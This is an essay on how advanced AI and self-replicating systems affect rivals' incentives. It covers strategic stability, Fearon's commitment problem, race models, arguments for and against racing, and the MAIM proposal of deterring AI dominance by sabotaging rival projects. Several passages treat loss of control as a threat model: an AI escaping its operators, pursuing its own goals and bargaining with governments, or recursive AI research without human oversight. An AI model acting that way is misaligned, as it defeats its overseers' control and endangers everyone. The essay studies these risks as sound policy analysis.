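# How advanced AI and self-replicating systems change the incentives for conflict, cooperation and stagnation

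## Strategic stability, existential risk and self-replication

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and self-replicating systems may change rival powers' incentives towards one another. Suppose two states distrust each other, and each is building a system that could give it lasting dominance over the other, or could escape control and ruin both. Each government can race to finish first, attack the other's laboratories before the other finishes, negotiate limits on both programmes, or stop its own and hope the other does the same. Which choice makes sense depends on what the technology does, what each government believes about the other, and whether either can trust the other's promises.

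Nuclear strategists, theorists of war and philosophers of extreme risk have worked on parts of this problem, and much of their vocabulary applies here. Three newer terms are specific to AI. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intent and the operators cannot reliably stop them.

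### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to arm. Over hours and days, it requires crisis stability, which means neither side feels pressure to attack merely because it fears the other is about to. Over years, it requires arms race stability, which means neither side needs more weapons to feel safe from such an attack.

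Officials use the term "strategic stability" much more loosely, sometimes to mean little more than friendly relations. Acton (2013) criticizes this usage in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*. He prefers the narrow meaning and argues that the same fear of a nuclear first strike undermines both crisis stability and arms race stability, but over different timescales. A state that expects such a strike may fire within minutes, disperse its missiles within hours, move weapons abroad within months or build new ones over years. In early 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan in the summer of 1961. Acton counts the resulting alarm among the reasons Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

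The standard remedy is a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and still retaliate. If both sides have one, neither can disarm the other. According to Cameron (2025), Cold War theorists therefore favoured survivable weapons, along with limits on weapons that could destroy the other side's arsenal and on defences that could withstand its weakened retaliation. Missile submarines are the usual example. A land-based missile can hit a city in retaliation or an enemy missile in its silo, so every missile one side adds threatens the other side's force. Submarine missiles are of little use against submarines hidden at sea, so Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that each side can build as many as it likes without the other needing to respond. Anti-submarine weapons undermine this arrangement, and navies want them for other reasons, such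 as protecting merchant ships. Washington and Moscow eventually adopted the idea in a joint statement of June 1990, agreeing to work at removing incentives for a first strike and to give priority to highly survivable systems (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

Critics doubt that the balance of weapons explains much about war and peace. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* adds that even Thomas Schelling, the economist most closely associated with strategic stability, wanted nuclear weapons to serve other purposes. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 he advised President Kennedy to plan for limited nuclear use to frighten the Soviet leadership, which is hard to reconcile with keeping both sides calm. Acton concedes most of the general criticism. He agrees that political quarrels cause wars, and says stability matters only once a quarrel has become severe, when nobody should feel forced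 to attack out of fear of being attacked. That seems right, but it makes strategic stability only one of several conditions for peace.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that sensors linked by machine learning might track submarines and mobile launchers well enough to weaken a state's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, though it adds that it is too early to judge this empirically. It is much less clear whether a rivalry over superintelligence has any counterpart to the missile submarine, a weapon meant to survive a first strike and retaliate.

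### The security dilemma and the commitment problem

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state is aggressive. Jervis gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed it to keep its sea lanes open, but any fleet strong enough to do that could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade. Jervis argues that the dilemma is more severe when attack is easier than defence, and when observers can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive AI are hard to tell apart, since a system that finds flaws in software can be used both to repair one's own networks and to break into someone else's.

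Mutual fear does not fully explain war. Because war is destructive, two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that gives each about what it could expect from fighting, without the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found two convincing explanations for why they might not. First, governments hide their real strength and resolve so that they can bargain better, and may therefore misjudge each other. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which a settlement both prefer to war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep the agreement after it grows stronger or sees a chance to win by surprise.

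Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other's promise. States can face the same problem. Suppose that two equal powers dispute something worth 100, that a war would cost each of them 15, and that whoever strikes first wins 60% of the time. Striking first is then worth 60 minus 15, or 45, to either side, so any peaceful split that gives each at least 45 will hold. If new technology raises the first striker's chance of winning to 70%, each side needs at least 55 to keep the peace, and together they need 110, more than there is to divide. Both would still prefer an even split to a war that they began simultaneously, which would leave each with an expected 35, but under any split at least one side would gain by attacking first.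 In general, peace fails in Fearon's model when the increase in a side's chance of winning from striking first rather than second outweighs the two sides' combined war costs.

Fearon doubts that history offers pure cases of war caused by a first-strike advantage. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same armies and weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often reduces the set of workable bargains and makes other disputes harder to settle. Wars caused by a first-strike advantage are pre-emptive, meaning that a government attacks because it thinks an attack on it is imminent. In a preventive war, a state attacks now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Both kinds of war arise because states cannot make binding promises, and Fearon considers preventive war more common.

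Powell (2006) argues that when rivals go to war over a prize they cannot divide, the underlying cause is also a commitment problem. Mastery through AI could be such a prize. Rivals could in principle settle who gets it another way, such as by lottery, if they could trust the loser to accept the result. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it, mostly because of commitment problems.

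### Two games

Theorists often reduce such situations to games with two players and two moves, in this case holding back or racing. Each cell of the tables lists state A's payoff first and state B's second, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
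|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

In the stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to cooperate. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, but any of them may run off after a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing.

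| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and each would race only if it doubted that the other would hold back. If we treat the payoffs as amounts, we can calculate how confident each side needs to be. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above 50%. If the payoff for being the only one to hold back drops from 1 to minus 7, because the loser of this race loses its independence, A needs to be more than 90% sure. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and it explains why states that can survive being cheated find it easier to cooperate.

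Governments may also misunderstand their strategic situation by overlooking the option of mutual restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, considered a railway race with Russia near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building after comparing the results if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

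How much talking helps depends on the game. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states in a true stag hunt would fail to coordinate, since each could simply tell the other what it wants. Jervis is less hopeful because the other side may misunderstand or lose control of itself, and voicing that suspicion tends to spread it. The incentive to lie also supports Jervis, since a government whose real payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma has every reason to claim that it is in a stag hunt, and so the claim alone proves little.

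Repetition is the usual solution to the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects to meet the other again can punish cheating later. This works for tariffs but not for Fearon's gunslingers, because a dead man cannot retaliate. A state facing a rival with a decisive strategic advantage might be in much the same position.

### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The concept goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". However terrible, a conventional world war does not qualify if humanity could recover from it.

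The second half of the definition covers stagnation, a lasting halt in technological, economic or moral progress. Bostrom measures the loss against everything people and their descendants might have achieved, so a civilisation that survives in fair comfort but never advances again has lost nearly all of it. In 2002 he called such outcomes "crunches", and one of his examples was a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to secure itself against revolt and then permanently stops technological progress. His 2013 classification lists permanent stagnation as a separate category alongside human extinction. A related danger is lock-in, in which a set of rulers, values or institutions becomes nearly impossible to change.

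Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than sudden extinction. The category also depends on a value judgement that not everyone shares, because he measures humanity's potential by a future of technologically enhanced "posthuman" beings. Readers who see no great loss in missing that future will count fewer outcomes as catastrophes. Still, the category complicates the choice between the two states at the start. If a permanent halt can be a catastrophe, stopping the race for good, or handing power to someone who can stop it, carries the same class of risk as the race.

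### Self-replication

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to build another machine as complex as itself. It needs a constructor that can build whatever a set of instructions describes, a copier that duplicates the instructions, and a controller that runs both and puts the copy inside the new machine. The instructions are therefore both carried out and copied. Without the copy, the new machine would work but could not reproduce. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

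A self-replicating system is software, an organism or a machine that makes working copies of itself, which can copy themselves in turn. Computer worms are a familiar software example, since they spread from one computer to the next without help. An AI system able to install itself on new servers would be a more capable version. Organisms replicate naturally, but researchers also worry about altered ones, including mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. The self-replicating machines that Bostrom feared, bacterium-sized robots that feed on organic matter, are also still hypothetical.

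Self-replicating systems matter to strategy because, unlike a bomb, they can keep multiplying after release and may harm whoever released them. Opinions differ on how this affects stability. Bostrom reports an argument that molecular manufacturing, the technology behind self-replicating robots, would be worse than nuclear weapons for both arms races and crises, with strong incentives to build up arms and to strike first. But the danger to the owner could also be a reason not to build such a weapon.

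### Three kinds of shared threat

People often suppose that rivals would unite against a large enough shared threat, one that endangers all of them at once. This idea covers three different situations.

An enemy with aims of its own can adapt to what rival powers do and offer one of them a separate deal, but a natural hazard has no aims and can do neither. Bostrom says an asteroid more than a kilometre across strikes the Earth about once in half a million years, and no power gains by bringing one closer. The rivals can then disagree only over who pays for the defence. That disagreement can be real, because protection from an existential risk benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed.

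Dangers that rivals create themselves are harder to escape, because the activity that creates the danger also gives an advantage to whoever pursues it. A side that holds back gives up that advantage while its rival may keep it. Nuclear arsenals are the clearest example. The danger can also arise by accident. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

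An AI system that escaped control and pursued its own goals would resemble a hostile power, perhaps one able to bargain with each government separately. Before any such escape, it is a product that rivals build on purpose, each hoping to profit from it. Analogies with an alien invasion or an approaching asteroid leave out this deliberate building.

Five views of what rivals will do, or should do, follow from different readings of these incentives:

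1. AI pushes rivals to race and to strike first, because the first to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and could not credibly promise to leave the others alone.
2. Threats of sabotage can keep the peace through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals meet any bid for AI dominance by sabotaging it.
3. No lead in AI would be decisive, so a rival that falls behind has time to adapt and little reason to start a war.
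4. A shared danger gives rivals reason to hold back, because a race that ends in loss of control has no winner.
5. Only a common authority can remove the danger, because states that stay free to break an agreement will always have to fear that someone is breaking it.

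## The view that AI pushes rivals to race and to strike first

A state that expects to fall behind in AI may have reason to start a preventive war. In Fearon's account, such a state fears the peace it will have to accept later, when its rival can demand more and war is no longer a good alternative. This can happen even if both sides agree about who is stronger today and who will be stronger in five years, because the expected shift is part of what gives the declining state a reason to attack.

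### When a declining state gains by attacking

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods, and they value both periods equally. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 if it fought now and p2 if it waited. The winner takes everything from then on. Fighting destroys part of what the two states are dividing, so the declining state loses c in each period that follows.

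If the declining state attacks now, it can expect p1 − c in each period, or 2(p1 − c) in total. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get now is the whole prize, 1, which the rising state might give up to buy time. In the second period the rising state will concede only enough to avoid a war, which is p2 − c, or nothing if that is negative. It could promise more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

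| | p1 | p2 | c | Fighting now | Peace at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Smaller shift | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Costlier war | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. In the first row, the rival's AI cuts the declining state's chance of winning from 70% to 10%, and even if the rival conceded everything today, that would not offset what the declining state expects to lose later. The second row represents an AI lead that helps its owner but isn't decisive, perhaps because the other side can copy much of it. The third represents a more destructive war, such as one between nuclear powers. Either change is enough to preserve the peace.

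However, if we add a third period just like the second, war becomes the better choice in both of the peaceful cases too (1.8 against 1.6, and 1.35 against 1.0), because one generous concession then has to make up for a longer decline. A decisive strategic advantage would by definition last, so the longer version is probably closer to what governments fear from superintelligence.

The result also depends on which state makes the offers. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) has the declining state make them, so that state keeps whatever both sides save by not fighting. War is then harder to justify because, over a long future, it requires a shift in power that outweighs the cost of fighting. Powell also stresses that if power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival with a series of small concessions, but a sudden shift is too large for any single concession to offset.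 This is why so much of the argument about AI and war depends on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, so progress keeps speeding up.

Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it had grown stronger. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made them more willing to risk one. He also argues that a rising state can avoid being attacked by giving away some of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. The equivalent for AI might be sharing chips or trained models, but a state that thinks AI will decide its future would be reluctant to share either.

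Governments might not follow this logic. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count war among the three great dangers of a race, but give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. Missiles might, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. But Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also help turn a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

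The science-fiction point seems the weakest of these. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a commission that in 2024 urged the US government to start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. They also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" People who believe that already accept the premise that makes preventive war tempting.

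### How AI might weaken nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect c to be high, but they keep it high only if the victim of an attack can still retaliate. AI might undermine that ability in several ways.

AI might help an attacker find hidden forces, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that even missile submarines could become much easier to locate. An attacker would still have to destroy nearly all of these forces at about the same time, since a few survivors could ruin its cities. But even the suspicion that a rival can do this is dangerous, because a state that thinks its enemy may have found its missiles has to take ambiguous warnings seriously and will want to be able to launch quickly.

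AI might also disable command systems. Missiles that survive an attack are useless if the order to fire never reaches them. Autonomous weapons could strike command posts and communications very quickly, and AI gives hackers better tools for breaking into military networks. If an intrusion stayed secret, a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised, and refuse to back down because it was relying on forces it could no longer use.

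An imperfect missile defence is worth much more to the side that attacks first, and both sides know it. Suppose a state has 400 warheads and an attack destroys 95% of them. The remaining 20 are still a terrible threat, but if the attacker's defences stop 90% of those, only two get through. The same defences would let 40 through if the victim fired all 400 first. Some writers also worry that advanced AI could produce a defence that nothing gets through.

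Finally, AI could speed up weapons and warnings, leaving leaders less time to check an alarm or call the other side. They may then be tempted to let software make some of the decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a nuclear launch. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have given assurances against it, though it is unclear whether every nuclear power would respect them. AI advisers could give calmer advice than frightened officials, but they could also miss things that people grasp intuitively or be deceived by an adversary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

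Nobody has shown that any of these methods would disarm a nuclear power. Fearon has argued more recently that countermeasures could defeat them, even if superintelligence were behind the attack. Rendall and colleagues reply that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack.

Powell points out that a government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. If striking first is a big advantage, each decision to keep negotiating shifts power to the rival. The same mechanism drives preventive war, where a declining state loses power by waiting. But not every offensive technology creates this problem. Fearon notes that some weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely without helping whoever moves first. Such weapons should make war less attractive to states that care mainly about survival. It therefore matters a great deal whether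 AI rewards the first mover or only makes total victory and total defeat more likely.

AI also makes relative strength hard to judge. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often don't measure what they are meant to. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would probably win.

### Trading safety for speed

A race could end in disaster without a war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

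A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The model is easiest to solve when no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

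Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
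| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes losing worse, so a team will accept more danger to avoid losing. Adding more teams usually raises the risk too. In the simplest case, cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but a team with more rivals is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

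Information about the teams' skill can increase the risk. If each team knows only its own skill, a weak team will take risks to compensate. If everyone's skill is public, the leader can see how close the second team is and will cut safety if its lead is narrow. If teams know nobody's skill, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety, and the risk is never higher than in the other two cases.

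There are exceptions. If skill matters a lot and teams know only their own, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7% to 4.0%. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, making everyone's skill public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

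In Fearon's theory, hidden strength is one of the main causes of war, so openness about strength should make war less likely. But in this model, openness about skill makes the race more reckless, so openness meant to prevent war could make accidents more likely. This finding is about skill, and doesn't count against letting rivals inspect each other's precautions.

The model also doesn't allow teams to stop, learn from a near miss or negotiate once the race has begun, and models that let rivals pause can reach different conclusions. No one knows the real values of μ and e, so the percentages are useful for seeing the direction of each factor's effect, but not as forecasts.

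### The case for racing

Supporters of racing often accept that it is dangerous but argue that losing would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He warns that if an authoritarian state won, it might use that advantage to impose totalitarian rule that nobody could ever overthrow.

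The race model shows why this argument can persuade. Suppose that racing raises one's own chance of building a working superintelligence first by 20 percentage points, lowers the rival's chance by 30 points and adds 10 points to the risk of disaster. With the model's payoffs, racing is worthwhile if e is above one third. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction would put e much higher than that, and could accept a far larger risk. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM (deterrence by sabotage) as an alternative to racing, warn that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" for this reason. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", a comparison that Rendall and colleagues quote.

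Aschenbrenner also argues that racing could make AI safer. A country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race model partly supports him. When every team's skill is public, the leader takes more precautions the larger its lead over the second team, and a large enough lead lets it take full precautions. But a country has to gain that lead first, and its rivals will be trying to catch up.

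Another argument for speed is technical. Researchers may need highly capable AI systems to learn how to control them, and may be able to use those systems as assistants. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research and gain little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set out this argument before criticizing it, reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before more capable ones replace it. A competitive race would also draw people and computing power away from safety, and many tests are useful only if a developer can stop when the result is bad.

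### Two papers against racing

Rendall and colleagues say a race would bring three risks at once: a country might lose it, it might provoke a war, or everyone might lose control of the systems they had built. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new. They think any analysis that leaves it out is seriously incomplete. A race would increase the risk of losing control by leaving less time for safety research, encouraging secrecy and making it harder for the leading powers to work together on essential safety problems. It might also let the least cautious developer determine the outcome.

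Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting an American safety regime, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm. The plan also relies on American leaders to care about safety once they are ahead, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the current Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. These objections are strong, but they don't address the fear behind the plan, since a Chinese monopoly would be no safer for Americans.

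The paper is more tentative about war than its title suggests. It doubts that preventive war is likely and concedes that superintelligence's effects on international relations are very hard to predict. People trying to work out whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The paper's case against racing therefore depends most on loss of control, which is also uncertain but has higher stakes.

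Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to argue against an AI race from premises its supporters accept. They consider only a country's self-interest, and for much of the paper they accept that AGI may come soon and could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. They list five kinds of catastrophe that a race would make more likely: a takeover by AI that pursues the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the first. Laws and political agreements would have to deal with much of the rest, and they take more time than a race allows.

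They summarize the argument by changing the payoffs of a two-player game in three steps. Each number is a country's payoff from the outcome named at the top of the column.

| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The racers' view** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Adding the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Doubting that a lead would be decisive** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
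| **Adding the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Making a race more dangerous does not change what a self-interested government should do, because racing alone is still better than mutual restraint, and racing together is still better than being left behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant choice in the third row. It is no longer strictly dominant, but racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The last row, a stag hunt, is the only one in which a country does better by holding back when it expects its rival to do the same.

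So their conclusion depends heavily on the last step, where the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. They justify this increase by the gains from cooperation and deterrence, such as agreed safety rules and ways to check that each side follows them. But they do not assess how likely states are to achieve these gains, and they say avoiding a race may be hard without them. They also warn readers not to read much into the numbers beyond their order.

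They take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race regardless. They call that case unrealistic, because each country's behaviour affects the other's. If the United States races, China has more reason to think it must race too, so believing that a race is inevitable could cause one. The racers overlook this effect because they treat their rival's behaviour as fixed.

That leaves the factual question of whether China is racing now. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. A year later, Rendall and colleagues saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also noted that the US government had repeatedly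 loosened its restrictions on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom both papers cite, concludes that claims of a Chinese race to superintelligence come almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States.

Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to China's public statements and behaviour. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way spreads.

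## The view that threats of sabotage can keep the peace

A government that fears a rival's AI project might attack the project instead of the country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that this prospect could keep the peace, because a power has little reason to bid for dominance if its rivals will sabotage the attempt. The name of their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a ruinous one in return.

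### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state because the rival could overpower everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would endanger every country, including its own, if it lost control. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expand on the first danger. They worry less about any single superweapon, such as a very good missile defence, than about a state that could keep inventing new weapons faster than others could respond. They don't think promises would help, since Russia would hardly trust an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful use.

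Both dangers are greatest during what proponents of this view call "intelligence recursion", an intelligence explosion in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. People would then have little oversight of the systems' successors. Proponents most want to deter this activity.

A state attempting sabotage would begin with espionage, which governments do anyway, and escalate if milder steps failed. It might secretly corrupt a training run (the long computation that produces a model), then launch open cyberattacks on data centres, then strike the buildings or their power supply. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already do this. Security at most laboratories is lax, the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile, and the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily buried beyond the reach of conventional weapons.

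They expect some version of this standoff to arise by itself, but to be stable only if governments manage it. Rivals would have to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also need to see enough of each other's work to distinguish a project aimed at dominance from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. The proposal is to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people, and for no state to fortify its projects so heavily that only a drastic attack could stop them. Formal inspections could later replace some of the spying.

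MAIM is named after MAD, but it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to punish an attack afterwards. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. MAIM therefore needs no retaliation, and it can work even if the victim never learns who the saboteur was. It also depends on AI projects being vulnerable to attack, whereas nuclear stability depends on weapons that can survive one. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this "inverts the true logic" of MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can build something easier to verify.

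Unlike punishment, denial leaves a state with little to lose by trying. In a RAND Corporation commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state that gives up its project ends up in about the same position as one that loses it to sabotage. Suppose a project costs 1 and success would be worth 20. If the state would lose nothing more than the project to sabotage, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping sabotage is above 5%.

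Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival continues. The rival has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it may avoid the riskiest methods if those are the most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortifies its laboratories and refuses to talk, it also reveals its intentions. These are real benefits, but slowing a determined rival achieves less than deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja also make the stronger claim that in practice no state would continue in the face of such a response.

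### Three claims and their odds

At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the same logic would apply with the roles reversed. Russia might have even more reason for sabotage, since it can't otherwise compete. The percentages are his personal estimates, each assuming that the claims before it are true:

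1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

The first claim is about what China believes, so it could be true even if no AI lead would really be decisive. China has capable spies and American laboratories are poorly protected, so China should be able to follow the laboratories' progress. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is harder, and Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The claim is most plausible if the critical period lasts from months to a few years, because China may not notice faster progress in time,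 and slower progress may never put the United States far enough ahead to frighten anyone.

On the second claim, Delaney expects China to take large risks to protect its sovereignty, because the United States could not easily commit to respecting it later. But missile strikes on a nuclear power's soil would break radically with existing practice, and China might also hope to avoid the problem by stealing or copying the leading models. Cyberattacks are much more likely than missile strikes, since states already use them routinely. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, physical attacks on data centres would seem less outlandish.

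The third claim depends on American politics. Delaney thinks the public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and a president could present a slowdown as a response to America's own safety concerns. China would probably have to limit its own programme too, because sabotaging American AI while racing ahead would invite retaliation. But hawks might prevail in Washington, or officials might assume the warning was a bluff because earlier Chinese "final warnings" came to nothing.

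Multiplying the estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage slows AI development by at least six months. They also imply about a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This would not necessarily mean war, since the Americans might just rebuild, but a policy that fails 40% of the time after attacks have begun is dangerous. The 25% figure may understate the case for MAIM, because the second claim counts only attacks that happen. If Washington held back because it expected sabotage, the claim would be false even though deterrence had worked. The figure is therefore a better estimate of the chance that sabotage will slow AI than of the chance that the threat alone will.

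### Can rivals see each other's progress?

MAIM requires governments to know when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Spies might also fail to report a breakthrough in time if it happens quickly, or miss it if they have to watch many laboratories whose work is spread over several sites. The access a government needs to monitor a rival's project more closely may also let it steal the results.

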